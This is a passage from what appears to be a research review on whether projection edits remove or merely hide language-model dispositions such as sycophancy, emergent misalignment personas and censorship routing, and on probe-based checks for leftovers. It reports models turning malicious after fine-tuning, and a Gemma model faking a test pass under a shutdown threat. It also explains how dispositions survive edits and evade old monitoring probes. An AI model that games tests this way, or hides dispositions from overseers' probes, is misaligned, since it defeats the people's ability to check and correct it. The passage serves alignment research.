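These results show that moral content interferes with other judgments, but not that overlap is why moral judgment survived the ordinary projection. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model may represent morality more strongly or more redundantly than the other values. Later layers could also have restored the component, since each edit covered only one layer.

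The overlap was also mostly one-way. Qwen's moral ratings were almost unrelated to grammar or price, so the grammatical and economic directions are unlikely to carry its moral judgment after an edit. It is more plausible that the moral direction could still influence what the model thinks a watch is worth if someone deleted the economic direction.

How much two values seem to overlap depends heavily on the examples used to build their vectors. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, built vectors for 21 workplace values, such as integrity and accountability. When they compared replies that followed every relevant value with replies that violated them all, the vectors for different values had cosine similarities of 0.91–0.94. The similarities fell to 0.09–0.45 when they compared replies to the same scenario under two prompts, one that listed all the relevant values and one that left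 out a single value.

If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.94, deleting one leaves only 34% of the other's length, compared with 89% at a similarity of 0.45. A direction for "integrity" built from the broad comparison is mostly a direction for following instructions about values in general. Deleting it would weaken many values at once, but could leave intact whatever distinguishes integrity from the others.

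*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these overlaps follow the pattern in Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, close together and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, far apart. The researchers built vectors for 20 values and checked whether values close together on the circle also had similar vectors.

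In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between the two was 0.46 for the difference of means and 0.51 for the best method. After instruction tuning, these fell to 0.24 and 0.33. So the circle describes only part of how the model arranges values, and it fits chat models less well than base models. Abootorabi and colleagues had first subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, which removes any general component like the one Mittal and colleagues found.

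Steering towards one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. We should not expect the same pattern from a projection, because it removes both ends of an axis. If conformity and self-direction point in opposite directions, adding the conformity vector strengthens conformity and weakens self-direction, while projecting that vector out removes both.

Another result from the same study is better evidence than the random perturbations that steering vectors are not unique. Some methods find a vector by directly optimising the model's answers. In the base model, these vectors steered the intended value about as well as vectors from other methods, but their arrangement had almost no relation to the circle (correlations of 0.03 to 0.12), and their effects on other values were less predictable. Vectors that seem to steer the target behaviour equally well can therefore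 differ in what else they affect.

If a disposition survives through overlap with a neighbouring value, the behaviour should persist mainly in situations that involve that value. For example, a model whose sycophancy direction has been removed might still give in when agreeing is also kind, but not when it is merely convenient. Removing the kindness direction as well should then reduce these cases, while removing an unrelated direction of equal size should not.

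### Detection without the old response

A model has to detect a situation before it can respond to it in a particular way, and an edit may change the response while leaving the detection intact. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) uses "routing" to mean the learned step from a detected concept to a kind of response. The test case is political censorship in Chinese language models. When asked in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, one model repeated propaganda, one gave facts, one made things up and one evaded the question.

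All of them encoded the topic as sensitive. Probes separated sensitive from ordinary questions perfectly in all nine models, but this was not enough evidence, because they did the same when Frank shuffled the labels at random. With 48 questions and thousands of numbers per vector, a classifier can fit any division. Frank therefore trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, accuracy was between 94% and 100% in the eight models tested this way.

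Frank then edited the direction that separates sensitive from ordinary questions in four models. Three stopped censoring and gave accurate answers, so they already had the knowledge. The fourth often replaced the censored events with wrong ones. Here too, an edit stopped most of a behaviour, but the edit was not an ordinary projection. In Qwen3-8B, the lowest strength tested was $\alpha = 2$, and most refusals persisted at that strength.

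Frank edited a direction for detecting the topic. The result shows that the response depends on that direction, but does not by itself show that detection survives the edit. Testing that would require training a new probe on the edited vectors.

The separation is clearer in the sycophancy experiments. In all eight models, Aamir and Bin Adil could tell perfectly from the internal vectors whether the user had objected, which is unsurprising because the text itself differs. They could predict much less reliably whether the model would give in, scoring between 0.57 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Their edit deleted the direction for giving in and left the one for detecting an objection, so the edited model probably still represents every objection.

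An instruction can also change a model's response while the model still detects the problem. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, DeepSeek-R1 refused 57 of 100 mildly questionable requests. When told to leave values out of its reasoning, it refused none. It still raised the concern in its written reasoning in 83 of the 100 cases, but set it aside every time. Anyone reading only the answers would have thought the model no longer noticed the problem. A projection edit could likewise change the answers without removing the detection.

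Two new probes trained on the edited vectors can test for this. One predicts whether the prompt contains the trigger, such as an objection, and the other predicts whether the model is about to give in. If only the first probe works and the behaviour has stopped, the edit has broken the link between detecting the trigger and giving in, but the model still detects the trigger. If the second probe also works, the disposition is still represented, and independent directions or a bad estimate are more likely explanations.

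### Later layers that rebuild what was deleted

When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. In the simplest form, a later layer writes the component along $v$ back into the residual stream. An edit at a single layer can't prevent this.

Editing every layer removes a direction completely only if the edit deletes the same direction throughout. The best estimate of a direction usually changes from layer to layer. When *The Pain Axis* deleted a different direction at each layer, the measured component along the pain direction fell by only about 40%, whereas the complete weight edit reduced it to zero.

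When an edit removes one fixed direction, a later layer can still turn differences that a linear probe misses into ones it can detect, along a direction that the edit doesn't cover. The image classifier that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied showed this pattern one layer after the edit.

A model can partly compensate for the edit without a learned backup, because a normalisation step before each block rescales the vector to a standard length. If that length is 1 and an edit deletes the first coordinate of $(3,4)$, the vector's length before normalisation falls from 5 to 4, so the second coordinate is normalised to 1 instead of 0.8. In this example, anything left in the vector that pushes towards the same behaviour becomes 25% stronger. A single direction usually makes up a much smaller part of the vector, so the effect in a real model should be smaller.

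Training a linear probe at each layer of the edited model can help distinguish an independent direction from rebuilding. The probes should be able to read an independent direction as soon as the trait first appears in the residual stream, whereas information that later layers rebuild nonlinearly should be hard to read at first and become easier in later layers.

Another test is to run the model on the same text with and without the edit and compare each later block's output. If a block's output increases the model's tendency to give in by the same amount in both runs, the block was already contributing and the edit failed to cover it. If that contribution grows only after the edit, the block is compensating for the deletion, and holding its output at the original value should make the edit more effective.

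## Does misalignment survive when its subspace is edited out of the weights?

Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is one of the most direct tests of whether an edit removes a disposition or hides it. Nadaf found a subspace for bad character, deleted it during and after training, and measured how easily the misalignment came back. Deleting it from the activations during training prevented the misalignment completely. Editing it out of the weights changed almost nothing, but the edit may have missed most of the places where the model writes into that subspace.

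### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on insecure code and found that the models also became malicious on unrelated topics, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or the same insecure code presented as teaching material, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

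One explanation is that the model treats bad advice as evidence that the assistant is a reckless or malicious character, who would behave badly on every topic. If so, the model should already have a representation of this character before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would only have to activate it.

### Finding the subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf looked for this representation in the original model, with no misaligned copy involved. The method has three steps:

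1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).
2. The model reads this answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
3. At each layer, one averages the internal vectors over the words of the answer and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one.

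The answer is identical in both readings, so the difference between the vectors must come from the description of the writer. Nadaf did this for twelve questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four axes that captured most of the differences in each domain. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. A subspace built the same way from differences in writing style overlapped with the shared persona subspace by only 0.18, so the persona subspace isn't mainly about tone.

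This shows that the model represents the description of the writer, but not that it would act on that description. To test whether it would, Nadaf fitted a separate version of the subspace, with up to four dimensions, at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf saved these versions before running any fine-tuning, so the later results could not influence the choice of subspace.

### Deleting and adding the subspace in the activations

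Another language model judged the answers to questions outside the training topic, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Intervention | No intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project it out throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Project it out after fine-tuning, while the model writes | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
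| Add its main direction to the untouched model | 0% | up to 45.4% | 0% |
| Project it out of the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | not run |

In the first experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and deleted the subspace at the three layers on every training step. This projection was turned off during evaluation, so the result reflects what the weights had learned. None of the model's 2,100 answers was misaligned. The misalignment rate stayed near zero after a second pass through the training data, and the method also worked with advice on extreme sports.

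The random control subspace had the same number of dimensions, but it probably contained much less of the residual stream's activity. Deleting any subspace that the model uses heavily might therefore have had some of the same effect. Nadaf did not run a control with a subspace that the model uses equally heavily.

A more serious problem is that the model also failed to learn the behaviour in the training data. Its share of reckless answers to financial questions fell from 90% to zero, and a fine-tune that taught the model nothing would also produce no misalignment. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser may itself be part of the disposition, in which case no edit could remove one and keep the other. But the projection might instead have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish these explanations.

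The second experiment deleted the same subspace from a model that was already misaligned. This removed 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%). The subspace therefore seems to matter much more for forming the disposition than for expressing it. However, the edit covered only three layers, and later layers could have compensated.

The third experiment added the subspace's leading direction to the untouched model. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical internal vector at each of the three layers. Misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a dose of 0.15 to 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30, while random vectors of the same length produced none. At 0.5, most of the text was incoherent. This direction can produce misalignment without fine-tuning, but that doesn't show that ordinary misalignment depends on it. The same limit applied to the pain direction.

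In the fourth experiment, Nadaf applied the projection to the weight updates instead of the activations, training only the matrices that write to the residual stream and removing the persona component from every update to them. This had no effect, probably because the updates could still change what the matrices wrote in other directions, and later layers could then use their existing weights to turn those changes into a persona component.

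### Three edits to finished weights

Nadaf tested the edits to finished weights by measuring a margin, without sampling any new answers. The margin is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned answer to the same question, averaged over many questions. When the margin rises by 1, the misaligned answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one.

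The first edit was meant to remove the disposition to be a bad assistant without removing the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf estimated a direction for the disposition, removed the part it shared with the ability, and projected the rest out of the attention and MLP output matrices of layers 18, 24 and 30. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23, and a similar margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46. A selective edit would have lowered the first margin much more than the second, but the difference between the two drops was within the noise. However, Nadaf tested this edit on the original model, which had hardly any misalignment to remove.

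The second edit did use misaligned models, the three organisms trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update to their weights that writes into the persona subspace. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30, and the edit lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15. A much larger effect was unlikely, because the edit removed only 0.3% of the update. If that figure refers to squared length, a random subspace of the same size would contain about 0.2%, so the update was barely more concentrated in the persona subspace than chance would predict.

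For the third edit, Nadaf projected all twelve dimensions of the persona subspace out of the same six matrices in the original model, then tested whether the edit had removed anything or only hidden it.

### The reconstitution test

The reconstitution test measures how hard one has to push the edited model before it starts to favour misaligned answers. It works as follows:

1. Edit the model and record its misalignment margin.
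2. Add the persona direction to its internal vectors in increasing doses (0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30) and record the margin each time.
3. Find the lowest dose that raises the margin by more than 4 above its starting value.
4. Do the same with the unedited model and compare the doses.
5. Extract the persona subspace again from the edited model, in case the disposition has moved to a new direction, and repeat the test with that.

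If the edit has removed the disposition, the edited model should need a larger dose, or its margin should rise more slowly. Neither happened.

| Model and added direction | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Dose that passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited, original persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited, re-extracted persona direction | 76.1 | 0.15 |
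| Edited, random direction | 1.1 | not reached |

The doses are far apart, so the test would miss a small difference in the threshold dose. The slopes are more informative, and they show the edited model was 21% more responsive than the unedited one (interval 12% to 37%). The re-extracted subspace was also nearly the same as the old one, with about 97% of it inside the space the edit was supposed to clear.

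At the threshold, where the shift in probabilities starts, the misaligned answers have become about 55 times more likely relative to the aligned ones. They started out so unlikely that the model still gave the aligned answers a higher probability on average, even at the highest dose. In the earlier experiment, a dose of 0.15 made only 0.3% of the untouched model's answers misaligned.

### How the subspace could still be there

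Most of the persona subspace was probably never removed, although Nadaf describes it as having "re-formed". By layer 30, about thirty layers have each added two outputs to the residual stream, and the edit covered only six of those roughly sixty outputs. The other blocks and the embedding could still write into the subspace.

The 97% figure also describes the direction of the re-extracted subspace, not the strength of the signal in it. Suppose the reckless and cautious readings originally differ by 10 units inside the cleared space and by 1 unit outside it. The inside part then accounts for 99% of the squared difference. It still accounts for 96% after an edit halves it to 5 units. A figure of 97% is therefore compatible with both an edit that weakened the signal considerably and one that did nothing.

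### Would any edit have passed?

A complete weight edit would probably have failed the reconstitution test too. It would stop the model from producing any component along the persona direction, but the test adds that component from outside. The edit would not change the weights that later layers use to read the component, so they should respond much as before. To pass, an edit would have to change how the later layers read the direction, for example by projecting it out of their input matrices.

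The test would also count a perfect repair as a failure. Its unedited comparison model is the original Qwen model, which isn't misaligned, and that model crosses the threshold at a dose of 0.15. A misaligned model restored exactly to the original would cross it at the same dose.

So the test measures how susceptible a model is to a push in one direction. This matters because further training might push the model the same way. But the third edit can't show that a hidden disposition survived, since the original model did not have the disposition. The second edit is better evidence because the models were already misaligned before it. It left their preference for misaligned answers almost unchanged, so it neither removed the misalignment nor hid it.

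### Return under a trigger prompt

A hidden disposition might also return without any injection, when a prompt resembles the context in which the model learned it. Nadaf tested the edited model with a prompt modelled on inoculation, a training method that presents bad examples as something the user requested, so that the model has less reason to infer a bad character. The margin rose, passing the threshold according to the main text but not according to the appendix and its table. The table also gives no result for the unedited model under the same prompt, so the rise may be unrelated to the edit.

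Better evidence for this kind of return comes from other methods. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation. All three made the models look aligned on general tests, but the models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data. Nadaf adds that the remedies did lower the misalignment rate on such prompts, so they did more than hide the misalignment. None of them is a projection edit, but the same kind of test would work for a projection edit.

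### Was it the wrong subspace?

The weight edits may have failed more because of the choice of subspace than because of a general limit of weight edits. Nadaf found the subspace from differences in the model's internal vectors, then assumed that the same directions should be deleted from the matrices that write to the residual stream. But suppose fine-tuning makes layer 10 write along some direction $a$, and layer 15 converts $a$ into the persona direction $v$. Deleting $v$ from layer 18's output matrices would leave the change in layer 10 in place.

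Nadaf accepts this limit and reports that the edited directions overlapped with the misalignment direction, as it appears in the output matrices, about as much as expected by chance. That measurement came from an earlier version of the experiment, and no surviving data can confirm it. However, the second edit removed only a tiny share of the update, which also suggests that the overlap was small.

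Earlier work on the same Qwen model also suggests that a better edit is possible. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues computed a difference of means from a misaligned model and deleted that one direction at every layer, which cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. A complete weight edit with the same direction should have nearly the same effect, because the two operations are equivalent. That would prevent nearly all the misaligned answers, but it wouldn't show whether the disposition was gone or hidden.

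Nadaf also found eight directions in which the three organisms' weight updates were concentrated. In a new fine-tune, 17% of the update to the output matrices lay in these directions, about a hundred times more than expected by chance. Nobody has tried deleting them from a finished model. When Nadaf blocked them during fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, while the model's ability to portray bad characters declined much more. This is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out deletion, because training can use other directions when some are blocked and a finished model can't.

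Another option is to use the gradient of the persona component with respect to the weights to find which weight changes would reduce it. Nadaf did not try this. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) proposes a training method that uses such gradients. The method pairs each prompt that evokes the unwanted persona with a matched prompt that doesn't, and measures the original model's persona component on the matched prompt. It then trains the weights to move the component on the first prompt towards that level, while a second loss term preserves the rest of the vector. The target level comes from the matched prompt, so it varies between prompts and need not be zero.

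### Steering away during training can backfire

Projection during training prevented misalignment in Nadaf's experiment, but a similar-looking intervention made it worse. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed multiple of a persona direction from its internal vectors. Over three runs, the subtraction raised the average share of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the share from 19.2% to 28.4%. Steering with random directions of the same length left misalignment at or below its usual level.

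Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose fine-tuning would normally raise the persona component to 3 because this helps the model fit the data. If steering subtracts 4, the model has to produce 7 for the later layers to receive 3. When the steering stops, they receive all 7. Under projection, the later layers receive 0 whatever the model produces, so producing more doesn't help fit the data.

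This would explain why the two interventions have opposite effects, but the experiments also used different training methods. Drake and Eberstadt updated all the model's weights in the steering runs, whereas Nadaf used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The type of data is a less likely explanation, since both studies used openly bad advice. A clean comparison would run projection and steering on the same data with the same training method.

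### Do other studies find the same thing?

The reconstitution test appears to have no published replication, but other groups have repeated parts of the study. Drake and Eberstadt projected a persona direction out of Qwen2.5-32B while training it on insecure code with LoRA. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was projected out. The model still learned to write insecure code, doing so 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the random control. So preventing broad misalignment doesn't always stop a model from learning the trained behaviour, although the prevention was also less complete than in Nadaf's experiment.

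Deleting a direction after training also partly worked in another study. Drake and Eberstadt took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice and deleted its own persona direction in a band of layers, which cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Deleting the direction in all layers cut the rate to 3.1% but made the text less coherent. Deleting a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not help.

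In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that deleting the wrong direction can increase misalignment. They trained Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, which made 4.48% of its answers misaligned. Deleting the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but deleting the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, whereas those from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77.

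This may explain why Nadaf's three organisms shifted in almost the same direction. Nadaf took this as evidence of a single shared structure, but all three had learned from questions and answers in which a user asks for advice. Li and colleagues found that misalignment fell by about half on average when they rewrote the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice.

Li and colleagues also doubt that the models adopt a general evil persona. Their fine-tuned models were most misaligned on prompts whose internal vectors were close to those of the training data, and the rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73. Models they instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. If misalignment depends on similarity to the training data, an edit based on a description of a reckless writer may miss some of it.

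A direction that produces misalignment may be the wrong one for reducing it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tested this with individual features, which are directions that a separate network learns from a model's activations. Steering against one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1%. But the features that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across all the training topics. This fits Nadaf's finding that adding a subspace could produce misalignment in 45% of answers, while deleting that subspace removed only about a third of the misalignment.

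Emergent misalignment is less reliable than the first reports suggested. Nadaf cites a replication attempt, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. In that study, models learned the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early can avoid the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that how quickly it appeared to be repaired depended largely on the length of the training answers. In Nadaf's own model, training on insecure code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the same code presented as teaching material produced 4.5–8.0%. The judged answers therefore did not show the contrast that originally defined emergent misalignment, in which insecure code misaligns the model more than the teaching version does, and may even have shown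 the reverse.

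## How can one look for what an edit left behind?

When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited Qwen model, it was nearly the same as before. Extracting a subspace again is one way to search for what an edit missed, and other methods can find things that it can't. Suppose researchers have projected a sycophancy direction out of every layer, and the model now gives in to users less often. They could look for the rest of the disposition in this order, from the weakest check to the strongest:

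| Step | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the component along the deleted direction | Places the edit failed to cover | Everything in other directions |
| Train a new linear probe on the edited vectors | A remaining difference between the two classes' average vectors | Classes with equal averages but different distributions |
| Estimate the direction again | Where the remaining difference points and how large it is | The same as a linear probe |
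| Train kernel classifiers and small neural networks | Differences that no straight boundary can capture | Patterns too complex for the classifier or the sample |
| Cluster the vectors and inspect nearest neighbours | Groupings that nobody thought to label | Traits that account for little of the variation |
| Repeat at every layer and on new topics, phrasings and languages | Information that later layers rebuild, or that only some prompts evoke | Contexts that nobody tried |

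These checks show only what information someone can read from the vectors. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to intervene on the model while it runs.

### Why an old probe gives false reassurance

One way is to train a new probe on the edited vectors, because a probe trained before the edit can miss information that remains. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows this in small sequence models that track a running state, such as how deeply the brackets in a text are nested. Jiang projected out the direction a probe relied on, which made that probe useless, but a new probe trained on the edited vectors was as accurate as the old one had been before the edit (1.000 both times in one model, 0.987 and 0.988 in another).

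Jiang explains this with a small example. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The model's behaviour may collapse or stay the same, depending on which coordinate the later layers use, but in either case the edit has not erased $y$.

This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE, because Jiang deleted the probe's direction and not the difference between the class means. In the example, the means are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so deleting the direction $(1,1)$ would have erased $y$ completely.

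Further training also makes an old probe less reliable. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model continued training on a coding reward, but only to 0.792 when researchers trained a new probe at each checkpoint. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that an old probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

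### New linear probes

The closest data on values come from Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, malice and humour, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. New linear probes detected the traits with an average accuracy of 89.3% before any edit, 66.3% after LEACE removed one dimension, and 66.9% after twenty rounds of INLP. Random edits of the same size left the accuracy at about 89%.

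LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover new distributions or accuracy scores. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted each edit to 120 examples and tested the probe on different questions, so it could still detect some of the trait. Their labels also record whether the model was told to show the trait or its opposite, so a probe may detect role-play instead of a standing disposition. They didn't generate any replies after the edits, so we don't know whether behaviour changed.

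A test set of 40 examples has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of 65%. With 400 examples, the margin is about 5 points.

### Estimating the direction again

After a full projection along $v$, every edited vector has no component along $v$, so any direction estimated from those vectors is perpendicular to $v$. Zero overlap with the old direction therefore doesn't show whether the edit left anything behind. Overlap is informative only when the edit was incomplete, as Nadaf's was, and even then it doesn't measure how strong the remaining signal is.

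Researchers should instead measure how large the new difference of means is compared with the scatter, and whether two halves of the data give the same new direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.82, compared with only 0.01 for random control directions, so 0.82 is a useful benchmark. A similarity of about 0.82 between halves of the edited data means the edit left a real difference, while a similarity close to zero means the new direction is probably noise.

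### Nonlinear probes and nearest neighbours

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give an example in which a linear probe is too weak to detect what training left behind. They trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop outputting one feature. When this second round of training could change the whole network, a linear probe for that feature fell to an AUROC of 0.511, close to chance, but a classifier built from decision trees still scored 0.722. The remaining signal was faint, and adding noise a tenth as large as the original internal vectors lowered the trees' score to 0.502.

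No single kind of nonlinear probe is enough. Simai and colleagues tested their own erased vectors with three kinds, training each from scratch. On one dataset of tweets, where guessing would be right 50.1% of the time, a neural network scored 52.9%, a kernel classifier scored 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest of the three, scored 57.3%.

Researchers can also compare neighbouring vectors without training anything, as Gonen and Goldberg did with debiased word vectors. For each exchange with a user, they would find the exchanges with the most similar vectors and compute how often the model gave in during them. These neighbours will mostly share a topic, so a fair test uses exchanges about the same question, including some where the model gave in and some where it didn't. Clustering will also mostly group exchanges by topic, and it will miss a trait that only slightly affects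 the distances between vectors.

### Other layers, topics and formats

A result at one layer and one token position doesn't show what remains in the rest of the model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to tell passages that a model had memorised, such as software licences, from paraphrases of them. They tested each probe on a passage left out of its training. When they projected out the probe's direction at the fourth of six layers in the small model Pythia-70M, the signal fell by three quarters at that layer but had partly recovered by the sixth. They also trained the model to make the two kinds of passage look alike at the last token, but a new probe on the activations averaged over all tokens still reached up to 95.5% accuracy.

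Jiang points out that some software libraries normalise the last layer's vector before storing it, so a researcher can end up probing one vector and editing another.

Testing a probe on new topics helps only if something besides the topic also changes. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as science. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the shared prompt template instead of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of instructions for producing honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A sycophancy probe therefore needs testing on objections in a new format as well as on new questions. Testing it on translated prompts would show whether it depends on particular English phrases.

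### Four controls

**Random subspaces.** Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of which ones they are. In Jiang's bracket task, even random deletions began to hurt performance after about 32 directions. A random subspace used as a control should have the same number of dimensions as the edited subspace, and ideally the model's vectors should vary about equally in both.

With few examples, a probe can look accurate by luck, so researchers should also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels for comparison. Rupa and Andy used the best score from five layers and counted a consistently wrong probe as one that worked, because its answers can be reversed. With these choices and only seven memorised passages, 5% of the runs with shuffled labels scored 92.9% or more.

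**The unedited model.** This shows how readable the trait was before the edit and whether the model showed the behaviour at all.

The fair comparison for an edited model is a model that never had the trait, because even a perfect repair wouldn't bring every probe down to 50%. Rupa and Andy trained a small model that had memorised nine secrets to imitate one that had memorised none. It stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe still scored 92.2%. The fair target was 66.1%, the probe's score on the model it imitated. Some of the signal can also come from the architecture, since a Pythia-70M with random weights produced about three fifths of the average signal found in the trained one.

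### Is the readable information used?

When a new probe finds information that an edit left behind, researchers can delete that information too and test whether the model uses it. If this reduces the remaining sycophancy more than deleting a random subspace does, the model was probably using the information. Jiang ran this kind of test for state tracking with INLP. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3%. Probes worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage.

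The post *Emotion steering moves cheat* reports a case in which the directions that predict cheating differ from the directions that change it. Its figures need checking because the post covers only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and LessWrong automatically rejected it under the site's rule against text written with language models.

The prompt told Gemma that it had failed a coding task seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. Gemma could attempt the task honestly or set a variable that faked a pass. It cheated in 26% of replies without steering, 44% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 4% when steered the other way. With 50 replies per condition, the gap between 4% and 44% is clear, but the rise from 26% to 44% is statistically borderline. On another task, where cheating meant copying a stored answer, steering towards calm and confidence instead reduced cheating from 46%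 to 8%.

The post's next experiment subtracted, at one layer, a direction taken from a probe that predicted cheating from the replies. Averaged over three conditions, cheating did not change according to one AI judge and fell by 9 points according to the other, entirely because of one condition. Each comparison has a margin of error of 20 to 25 points, so this rules out only a large and consistent effect. Without any intervention, one judge counted cheating in 80% of replies to the original task and the other counted it in 33%.

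Adding a direction based on stories about authorised and unauthorised agents did change cheating. The difference between adding and subtracting it was 14 to 52 points in seven of ten comparisons, although only one judge rated those replies. The emotion directions were never deleted, so the post's results don't show whether the predictive direction was the wrong one or whether deletion at one layer is just weaker than steering.

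*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) provides better evidence that a direction can predict a model's behavior well but control it poorly. It studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases had a success score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while steering with the average of four probe directions scored 0.530.

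### Causal measures of what is left

Even a correct edit can leave a property readable through things that correlate with it. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. Suppose a text uses "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. If an edit deleted the exact direction for grammatical number, a probe could still infer the number from the verb. To prevent this, the edit would also have to delete the information about which verb was used.

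Their solution is to break the correlation artificially. They split each vector into the part along the concept's direction and the rest, then combine parts from different texts. From the model's next-word probabilities, they compute four measures:

- *Erasure* is high if the rest of the vector gives the model no information about the concept.
- *Encapsulation* is high if the concept part alone gives it all that information.
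- *Containment* is high if the concept part affects nothing else.
- *Stability* is high if the rest preserves everything else.

Each of the four scores ideally equals 1. For directions found with LEACE in GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, the averages were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. The concepts were grammatical number, grammatical gender and the sentiment of restaurant reviews. For sentiment, erasure usually looked worse under a measure that ignored the correlation than under the causal measure.

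Sycophancy has similar correlations. If the model gives in more often to upset users, a probe can use the user's distress to predict whether the model will give in, even after an edit has broken the link between the two. Researchers could take the vector from an exchange with an upset user, replace its sycophancy component with the one from an exchange with a calm user, and see which answer the model prefers. This would work best for trivia questions, because the measures need a list of words for each outcome, such as the right answer and the user's wrong one.

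### A trait that shows under one prompt and not another

A trait can also disappear from a model's answers without any projection edit. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a preference for owls into a copy of Qwen2.5-7B and passed it through ten more generations by subliminal learning. Each new generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers that the previous generation produced. They ran this process three times, each with a different starting teacher.

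With Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth generation named owls in 38 of 180 answers about animals, but with an empty system prompt it never did. Yet on all 20 test prompts, the students' internal vectors had shifted from the original model's vectors toward those of the owl-loving teachers. A decoy direction, computed from two sets of prompts about dolphins, also gave positive readings, so a positive reading alone doesn't show a love of owls.

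Steering was a more specific test. Vo and colleagues took the average difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original. With an empty system prompt, the steered model named owls in 18.9% of answers. It never named owls when the difference came from a lineag​e that never had the trait or from one that failed to pass it on.

There are two reasons for caution. The added vector was 93% as long as a typical internal vector at that layer, so the intervention was strong. The direction also came from the students' vectors under the default prompt, where they still named owls in about a fifth of answers. The study therefore doesn't show that one can find such a direction using only prompts where the trait doesn't appear.

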